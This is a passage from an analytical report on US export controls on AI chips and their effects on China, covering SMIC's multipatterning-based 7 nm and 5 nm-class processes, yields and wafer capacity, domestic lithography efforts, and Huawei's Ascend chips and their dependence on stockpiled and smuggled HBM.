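The quickest effects were on finance. Bankers began to reconsider plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was going to supply computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Hindustan Times. Aolani said it was working to stay compliant. Lenders to such projects rely on the customer's payments and the value of the chips, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a refused licence can reduce both. A deal could therefore collapse before the bureau has refused a licence.

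Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to close off most remote access for Chinese laboratories. Bob Chen, the Shanghai investor who spoke of a "total lockdown", wrote in an essay that Chinese AI models faced their darkest hour. The essay circulated widely before it was taken down, The Straits Times reports.

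There is less evidence of an effect on the models. The developer Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. An unnamed source told Reuters that the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can hardly explain the whole delay, since it took effect only on 19 November and existing arrangements have until February. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, but only if it lost all its overseas computing power.

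American developers were acting against distillation at the same time, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that measures against distillation mostly slow updates to existing models, because they affect the later stages of training. He expects the loss of rented chips to hurt the large early training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, the first delays will reflect the measures against distillation more than the rule, whose effects will appear mainly in the models due in 2027.

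### Evasion and exceptions

Chinese companies are looking for ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious ties to China, according to industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times. The insiders think this would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find.

Data centres inside the United States are the more serious gap, because the rule covers exports, and a sale to an American company operating in the United States isn't one, even if the company's parent is foreign. The Carnegie Endowment says the bureau has few tools for restricting who uses those chips remotely. Closing the gap would probably require the authority that Congress declined to provide.

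An operator abroad could also put its Chinese customers in many unconnected data centres, each below the limit. A hundred such sites would hold about 75,000 H100s. No one could train a single large model across them, because that would require connecting the sites, which would then count together toward the limit. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites, although a service that balances its traffic across them would also count as linking them. The operator would have to run each site as a separate business.

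The exception for recommender systems could help companies train language models even if they obey it. ByteDance could run its video recommendations on rented chips abroad and train language models on the chips this frees in China. A customer willing to break the rules could train language models on chips rented for recommendations, and a distant seller would struggle to notice.

Enforcement against foreign operators depends largely on the threat of cutting off future chip supplies. That threat should work on a data centre company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese customer willing to pay extra.

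Washington could also loosen the rule without changing its text. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it could approve large rentals as exceptions, much as it authorised hundreds of thousands of chips for China under the January policy. The government could also revise the rule after comments close on 19 January 2027, or suspend it in trade talks with Beijing, as it did in 2025 with the restriction on subsidiaries of listed companies. Some American lawmakers want to make such reversals harder and are considering giving Congress the power to block individual export licences.

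## Making advanced chips at SMIC without EUV machines

American rules on selling and renting chips don't cover chips that a Chinese factory makes from a Chinese design. The US has to limit those by restricting the factory's access to chipmaking machines, and in 2023 a phone with a Chinese-made chip led many people to doubt that this was working.

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC had made the main processor, the Kirin 9000S, on its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips with DUV machines by 2018, and Intel has also made them this way. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, Dick James attributes the surprise at SMIC's chip to a mistaken belief among journalists and politicians that 7 nm chips require EUV machines.

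The US government had also tried to stop SMIC well short of this. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the Trump administration tried to keep the company from going beyond 10 nm, and the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to chips older than 14 nm.

SMIC's achievement was less new than it seemed. The company was selling 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022 and had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. Mining chips are easier to make because they lack the dense on-chip memory of a phone processor, so the Kirin showed mainly that SMIC had learned to use its machines better. Chinese state media called the Kirin proof that the sanctions had failed, but CSIS concluded only that they had not achieved everything Washington wanted. CSIS was sure that SMIC had used American machines and thought Huawei had probably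 designed the chip with pirated American software.

### Fine lines from coarse light

A lithography machine cannot print lines closer together than a limit set by its light and lenses:

smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. k₁ describes how well the factory has tuned the process, and it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an aperture of 1.35 by shining it through water, so the smallest pitch they can print in one exposure is about 71 nm. In practice factories stay nearer 80 nm. SMIC's N+3 process has a wire pitch of 32.5 nm, so no DUV machine can draw its wires in one exposure.

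Multipatterning gets around the limit by using chemistry to multiply the lines that the machine has printed. The usual method for dense parallel lines, self-aligned double patterning, works like this:

1. The scanner, as engineers call the lithography machine, prints lines 80 nm apart, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer as ridges.
2. The factory coats everything with a thin, even film, then etches it off the flat surfaces. The film survives only on the two sides of each ridge.
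3. The factory dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, and the walls are 40 nm apart.
4. It etches the pattern of the walls into the material underneath.

Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the walls as ridges for a second round, so lines printed 130 nm apart end up 32.5 nm apart. SemiAnalysis' teardown laboratory found signs of both methods in Huawei's 2025 phone processor, the Kirin 9030. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the raised parts of the transistors and the tightest wires, and double patterning for the next two layers of wiring. TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only double patterning for its wires.

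These methods produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the factory has to make further exposures to cut them. Every cut must land on the right line.

Extra exposures take time on the scanners, which are among the most expensive machines in the factory. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that SMIC's 7 nm process needed about 60 exposures per wafer and that one ASML scanner could manage about 165 exposures an hour, half of what ASML claimed for its latest model. At that rate, each wafer needs about 22 minutes of scanner time, and ten more exposures per wafer would cut the scanners' output by a seventh. Each extra round of patterning also adds deposition, etching and cleaning.

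Alignment gets harder as well. The wires in the tightest layer of N+3 are about 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves gaps of only about 10 nm, so a cut misplaced by a few nanometres can damage the neighbouring wire. A film that is slightly too thick also puts every line it defines slightly out of place.

In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Since lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, the whole wafer would cost 17% to 18% more, which they rounded to 20%. A government that wanted the chips could easily pay that. But the estimate is per wafer, and the cost of each usable chip also depends on how many chips on the wafer work.

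### Why large dies suffer most

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies with no defect, A is the area of a die in square centimetres, and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose D is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. A die of 665 mm², about the size of each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, has an area of 6.65 cm²:

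Y = exp(−6.65 × 0.2) = exp(−1.33) ≈ 26%

For a 400 mm² die, the result is exp(−0.8), or about 45%.

Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer's round edge. A 300 mm wafer fits roughly 80 of the large dies, of which about 21 work, or about 143 of the smaller ones, of which 64 work. With the smaller dies, a wafer yields three times as many working dies and about 1.8 times as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two 665 mm² dies in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC.

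The table applies the formula to several defect densities. The 137 mm² die is the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone processor made on N+2.

| Defects per cm² | Basis | 137 mm² | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | TSMC's N5 and N6, per Patel and colleagues | 91% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.14 | SMIC's N+2 in 2023, from the same article | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.20 | Illustration | 76% | 45% | 26% |
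| 0.26 | Epoch AI's assumption of a 70% yield on the phone chip | 70% | 35% | 18% |

The 0.14 figure is hearsay from sources in China, as Patel and colleagues admit. They cited it to rebut claims that SMIC's yield was only 10%, which they called nonsense. The formula partly supports their doubts. A 10% yield on a 137 mm² chip would mean about 1.7 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only about one in 70,000 dies of 665 mm² would work. SMIC would have had to improve enormously before it could make large AI dies.

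Two years later the same firm was less positive. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes poor, partly because AI dies are so large. Both judgements can be right, as the table shows, because the same defect density gives a lower yield on a larger die, so a yield is hard to interpret without the die size. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum copy of a Korean press report, gives an expected 5 nm yield of about 30% and a price 50% above TSMC's. That yield implies a good defect density of about 0.18 per square centimetre if it is for a large AI die, but nearly 0.9 if it is for a phone chip, in which case almost no large AI dies would work.

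If SMIC's wafers cost 18% more than wafers made with EUV, and the first two rows of the table hold for both companies' 5 nm processes, a working phone chip costs SMIC about 30% more than it costs TSMC, and a working 665 mm² die costs nearly 90% more. These rough estimates probably understate SMIC's extra cost, because a new process with more steps usually starts with more defects.

In some respects, the formula underestimates the yield of big dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers can add spare circuits so that a die can be sold with a faulty section switched off. But the formula leaves out losses from dies that have no defect but run too slowly or too hot.

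### From N+2 to N+4

SMIC has published no roadmap for these processes, so outsiders reconstruct it from the products. STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+3's basic circuit cells are about 9.5% smaller than N+2's in both height and width. If nothing else changed, N+3's density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre implies about 93 million for N+2.

| Process | Status | Million transistors per mm² |
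|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | In phones since 2023 | about 93 (inferred) |
| SMIC N+3 | In phones since 2025 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | Planned | about 138 (projected) |
| TSMC N6 | Mature | 108 |
| TSMC N3P | Used for Nvidia's 2026 chips | 224 |

SMIC matched TSMC's N6 process, which can use EUV, partly through design techniques. For example, SMIC places electrical contacts directly above the active part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do in N6.

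SMIC's chips are less energy-efficient than their density suggests. STEEL Team and colleagues found that one of Apple's low-power processor cores did 20% more work on integer tasks than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so it overstates how far behind SMIC is. But Apple's chips are also made on newer TSMC processes that waste less power. In a data centre full of AI chips, wasted power continuously adds to the electricity bill.

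The projection for N+4 is theoretical. SMIC would have to fit the same circuit into a shorter cell with fewer wires, which would push at least one more wiring layer into quadruple patterning. STEEL Team and colleagues regard each change as plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. Electronics360 reports that yields are already getting worse as SMIC moves to quadruple patterning (*Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them*, 2026). Dick James thought in 2023 that multipatterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and possibly 3 nm if Beijing ignored the cost.

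Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to start using N+4 with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. N+4 would match the density of TSMC's N5, which Huawei was using in 2020. TSMC should have moved on to its 1.6 nm-class process by then, and Epoch AI expects its density lead to stay at about two to one through 2030. If these forecasts are right, the controls keep SMIC roughly the same distance behind TSMC but don't stop its progress, so they work much better as relative denial than as absolute denial.

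### How many wafers

Density matters less to China's total computing power if SMIC can make enough wafers, but estimates of its capacity differ widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues made what they called a conservative estimate that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) cites a report of faster growth in 2026 but doesn't give the starting capacity.

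Nikkei's sources gave a much lower figure of fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably a month, for all of China, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Beijing reportedly hopes to add another 500,000 by 2030.

The Nikkei figure covers more companies than the SemiAnalysis one but is less than half as large. This may be because Nikkei counts output, while SemiAnalysis counts what the installed machines could process, and a factory leaves much of its capacity idle while its staff are still learning how to make the chips. The sources may also define "7 nm" differently. Neither publishes enough detail to show whether these differences explain the gap.

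By a rough calculation, the lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month would be just about enough for both Huawei's phones and its AI chips. Analysts in 2023 expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, mostly with SMIC processors. At 76% yield and 137 mm² per chip, those phones would take about 14,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 would take about 4,000 more, assuming each had two 400 mm² dies and the dies yielded 45%. Huawei could therefore make many more AI chips by making fewer phones. SemiAnalysis reached a similar view using a different method, forecasting that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascends, which also need scarce memory.

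SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with a 7 nm process. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC, on the government's orders, is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry. Hua Hong's 7 nm output will be small at first, several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues thought these might together outproduce SMIC. Restrictions that name SMIC are less effective once other companies know how to run its processes.

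### The machines SMIC already had

SMIC made its 7 nm chips largely with equipment it had bought legally. After the 2020 listing, the Commerce Department by default refused SMIC only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and very few items met that description. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one generation of chips to the next. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, according to a Reuters analysis. From August 2021 it refused nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced sites.

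By September 2023 SMIC had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners from ASML and more on order, Patel and colleagues heard. Many were of the NXT:1980 type, the model behind TSMC's own 7 nm chips. They had also heard that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would have 15 scanners. Running without a pause at 165 exposures an hour, these would complete:

15 × 165 × 720 hours ÷ 60 exposures ≈ 29,700 wafers a month

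Their estimate of 30,000 is based on this and makes no allowance for maintenance. On the same assumptions, the 80,000 wafers that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2027 would need about 40 scanners, not many more than SMIC had in 2023. The real requirement is higher because N+3 needs more exposures and SMIC also uses scanners for older chips. Even so, a ban on new scanners would probably take years to limit SMIC's advanced output.

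Patel and colleagues say that Chinese buyers used the delay between American rules and the matching Japanese and Dutch ones to order years' worth of equipment. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In September 2025 ASML could still sell NXT:1980 scanners to China, including some SMIC sites.

Stockpiled machines are less useful without people and supplies to keep them running. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers could together make less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemical used in immersion lithography, according to Luke James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Factories can't stockpile years' worth of the chemical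 because it degrades in storage.

Some members of Congress want to use this dependence. The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would bar ASML from dealing with SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC. BIN.ua's *Конкурент ASML* (2026) reports that it would cover servicing and technical help for immersion scanners as well as sales, so it would affect machines already in Chinese factories. A ban on servicing should hurt sooner than a ban on sales, because scanners drift out of adjustment and their parts wear out. It is hard to say how quickly Chinese engineers could learn to maintain the scanners alone, since they have never had to on this scale.

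### China's own scanners

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up whose shareholders include SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei. The machine prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and would need multipatterning for 7 nm. It could replace ASML machines, but heise online's *7 nanometers* points out that it would not let SMIC make finer chips than it already does.

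By July 2026, a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing such scanners, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. It planned to deliver about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027 to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The sources did not name the company. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) identifies it as Yuliangsheng, Tom's Hardware names Shanghai Aishengna, and BIN.ua says that teams from several firms, including Yuliangsheng, worked on the machine.

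"Mass production" overstates the output of China's new DUV machines, given that ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. They still use some critical Japanese parts, and delays at Chinese suppliers are limiting output. According to The News International's *China reaches major milestone as domestic DUV chip tools enter mass production* (2026), they lag ASML's machines in performance and reliability and need more testing before factories can use them for volume production. Nobody outside the project has published the Chinese machines' speed or alignment accuracy. ASML's current NXT:2150i processes more than 310 wafers an hour.

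Those two missing numbers largely determine how useful the scanners are. If 20 of them matched the 165 exposures an hour assumed for SMIC's older ASML machines, they could support nearly 40,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At a third of that speed, they would support about 13,000. If they can't align one exposure accurately enough with the last, they can't make the critical layers of a 7 nm chip at any speed. SMIC could still use them for less demanding layers or for 28 nm production, and move its ASML machines to advanced chips.

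In June 2026, a month before the report, the AI Futures Project, a research group, expected commercial use of Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. The headline of a late-July article by Luke James gives a date as late as 2038 for the first viable 7 nm-capable machine. Deliveries in 2026 make these long forecasts look somewhat less safe than they did in June, but they don't refute them, because a factory can take many months to qualify a new scanner and may decide not to use it.

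EUV machines are much harder to build than DUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, with Huawei coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. According to Asia Times's account of the report, the machine fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. By July 2026 China's EUV effort was still at the prototype stage.

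Generating the light is an achievement, since the source is one of the hardest parts to build. A production machine also needs mirrors accurate enough to carry a pattern without blurring it, stages that position each wafer to within about a nanometre, and enough power and reliability to expose wafers day and night. The mirrors seem to be the largest gap. Zeiss in Germany makes them for ASML, and Chinese engineers have struggled to copy them. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that the team has salvaged parts from older machines and bought others second-hand through middlemen. That may provide enough parts for one prototype, but not for a production line.

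Beijing wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Volume production would come later. ASML delivered its first EUV test machines to research centres in 2006, and TSMC began making chips with EUV in volume in 2019. If China also took 13 years from the Shenzhen prototype, it would reach volume production in 2038. Chinese engineers should need less time, because they know that the design works and have ASML machines to study. If they took half as long, SMIC would still depend on DUV machines until 2031 or 2032.

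## Huawei's AI chips and the shortage of memory

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for the AI chips that Huawei plans to sell. But Huawei's best chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies have hardly begun to make the kinds Huawei wants. For about two years Huawei avoided the problem by using foreign memory. It also used foreign logic dies.

### TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory

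The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Since 2020, TSMC has needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around this in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denies doing any business with Huawei. McGuire estimates that TSMC made a total of nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

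Three million dies would go a long way. Epoch AI estimates that between late 2024 and the end of 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the older Ascend 910B, which has one logic die, and 610,000 of the 910C:

300,000 + 2 × 610,000 = 1.52 million dies

If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 1.9 million dies. It could have made all of these chips without SMIC. Nobody outside the companies knows how many it made that way, but Huawei's sales up to 2025 are poor evidence of what SMIC can do. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, so Ascends made since the middle of 2026 are a better test of SMIC. The Sophgo purchase should be harder to repeat now. The November 2026 rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to clear chips from designers without approved status, as Morrison Foerster explains.

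Most of the memory came from Samsung. Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million stacks, according to AI Frontiers, and Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the last month before the HBM controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, these 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI's assumptions show how much of this was left at the start of 2026:

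1. Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. Its 910Bs took four stacks each and its 910Cs took eight, about 6.1 million in all. With a fifth of the chips failing, Huawei used up about 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for about 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish the stockpile in 2026.

### Memory on decoy processors

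Smugglers can add to the stockpile because the December 2024 rule restricts separate HBM stacks, but officials judge a packaged chip mainly by its processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that it could be removed in China. SemiAnalysis thought this trade had stopped because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal.

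In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) relays a report by The Information that high-bandwidth memory is still being smuggled into China. One smuggler reportedly runs a firm that designs processors too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages travel to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them over the border in suitcases and cars. Workshops on the mainland then heat the solder to remove the memory and throw the processors away. The process ruins many of the memory stacks.

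The report relies on anonymous dealers and mentions no volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the volume of smuggled memory from the published revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that some analysts accuse of selling restricted memory to China. It counted revenue above the usual level as smuggling and converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. The result, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, is enough for about 150,000 of the 910Cs Huawei makes in 2026 and 80,000 of its newer 950DTs.

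At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360. That is consistent with a Shenzhen broker's statement to The Information that a unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, sold for several hundred dollars a year earlier. The broker now puts the price at about $4,000. Some of that is the smugglers' margin, but if the distributors' prices also rose, their 2026 revenue came from less memory than Epoch AI assumed.

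### One logic design, two kinds of memory

Huawei designed its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, around the shortage. It comes in two versions with the same logic dies and different memory.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | two of about 665 mm² | two of about 400 mm² | two of about 400 mm² |
| Compute | about 0.8 H100e | 0.5 H100e | 0.5 H100e |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB or 96 GB |
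| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB per second | 1.6 TB per second | 4 TB per second |
| Price per card, September 2026 | above 110,000 yuan | above 80,000 yuan | above 250,000 yuan |

The figure of 0.8 for the 910C is the one that Epoch AI's total for 2026 implies.

The letters in the names of Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips stand for the work each is meant to do. The 950PR is for prefill and for recommending products or videos, while the 950DT is for decode and training. Prefill and decode are the two stages in which an AI model answers a question. In prefill, the model processes the whole question at once, so a single pass through the model's numbers serves thousands of words. In decode, it writes the answer and rereads those numbers for each new piece. Slow memory therefore does much less harm in prefill.

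Huawei says both versions use HBM of its own design. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR and thinks its memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, since the Chinese memory maker CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM in early 2026. Huawei has not said who makes the memory, and Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have built memory somewhere between the two.

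The 950PR went on sale in March 2026 in a card called the Atlas 350, which Huawei says has 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). That may be fair for arithmetic, but the card's memory is less than half as fast as the H20's, so the H20 should be better for generating long answers.

The 950DT's two memory sizes, 96 GB and 144 GB, also seem to reflect the limited supply of memory. Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB version has four stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make the shorter stacks. The 96 GB version is unlikely to be a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, because that would have 108 GB and run at 3 terabytes a second, and both versions run at 4.

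Scarcity has raised prices too. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). TrendForce reports that the 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and the 910C about 90,000. Epoch AI had guessed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would have given it the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. But a smuggled B300 probably costs one and a half to two times the normal price, so a buyer in China would get roughly the same bandwidth per dollar from either chip.

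### The 2026 total, by source of memory

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 adds up the number that each source of memory can support. The last column converts these numbers to H100 equivalents using the figures above.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
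| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

About 43% of the compute from Huawei's AI chips depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers, and only 14% depends on Chinese HBM. Huawei's total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

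Epoch AI revisited the comparison on 24 September 2026, a week after Huawei announced a faster schedule. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, kept the figures of 1.5 million chips and a 25-fold gap. Epoch AI had read Huawei's old roadmap as a fourfold improvement over the next two generations of Ascend, and Huawei now promises sevenfold. Even so, Somala and Bye put Huawei "around four years" behind Nvidia, both per chip and in total compute, whereas Epoch AI had earlier put its chips three to four years behind through 2030.

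Part of the sevenfold gain comes from redesigning the chips to do arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers. This helps developers who can use such numbers, but the gain will probably be smaller when measured in H100e based on 8-bit speed.

### Other counts and forecasts

Huawei's sales so far support the total of 1.5 million for 2026. It shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to data from the market research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. To reach the total, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 1.6 times as many. In 2025 it shipped up to 1.7 times as many in the second half as in the first, if it shipped 812,000 over the whole year, as Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's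 domestic market* (2026) reports.

Most forecasts for 2025 were far too low. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips. McGuire's deliberately generous case of 800,000 was about right, though the shipments may include some weaker cards, which would explain part of the gap. For 2026, his central case is one million chips and his generous case is two million, so Epoch AI's estimate falls in the middle. Under all of these forecasts, Huawei has at most 5% of Nvidia's compute because its chips are much weaker.

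Forecasts of Chinese HBM production have been too high. Geopolitechs noted a 2025 Financial Times report that CXMT hoped to launch HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in 2026. In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that China would make enough HBM that year for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, which would require roughly 7 million stacks. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM implies only about a million stacks for Huawei, and even that now looks doubtful.

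In October 2026, people familiar with CXMT told Reuters that it would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). Only 20% to 30% of the memory was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like HBM3. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume.

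Deliveries of the 950DT are apparently late as well. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, a Russian article that is not a strong source, says the large systems built from the chip were still in testing and would ship in quantity at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It also quotes Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's chairmen, as saying that demand considerably exceeds supply.

Even if Huawei made no 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, its output that year would fall only from about 880,000 to 760,000 H100e, which is 3.3% of Nvidia's. The larger effect would come in 2027, when the Samsung stockpile is gone and Huawei needs CXMT to replace it. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip, so memory that CXMT starts in December 2026 would reach customers around May 2027.

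Huawei has moved up the schedule for its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, which leaves less time to secure memory for it. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) listed the chip for the end of 2027. Huawei now promises a version called the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, with 288 GB of memory running at 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimated SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. If so, the logic wafers for the 960DT were already in the factory by the summer of 2026, before CXMT had memory to go with them.

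One explanation, reported by The Information, is that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Each chip would need twelve 24 GB stacks or eight 36 GB stacks. At the broker's price of $4,000 a stack, the memory would cost $32,000 to $48,000, about as much as an entire 950DT.

Huawei is also developing HBM with a much wider connection than the Korean kind. It will present a design in 2027 with a connection 4,096 bits wide, compared with 1,024 for HBM3E and 2,048 for the newer HBM4, according to the Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). A wider connection moves more data at the same speed per wire, so slower memory dies could still deliver high bandwidth.

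Huawei bonds five whole wafers together, so it can't discard bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% (0.9⁵) of the stacks would have five working layers, even with perfect bonding.

### Why the gap is 200-fold, and then 100-fold

Epoch AI also asks what Huawei could make if it had nothing but Chinese HBM, with no stockpile, no smuggling and no 950PRs. It breaks the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

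gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

Usable HBM depends on how many wafers the memory makers devote to it and how much of the result works. Compute per gigabyte depends on the design of the AI chip. Epoch AI's median estimates are:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
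| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

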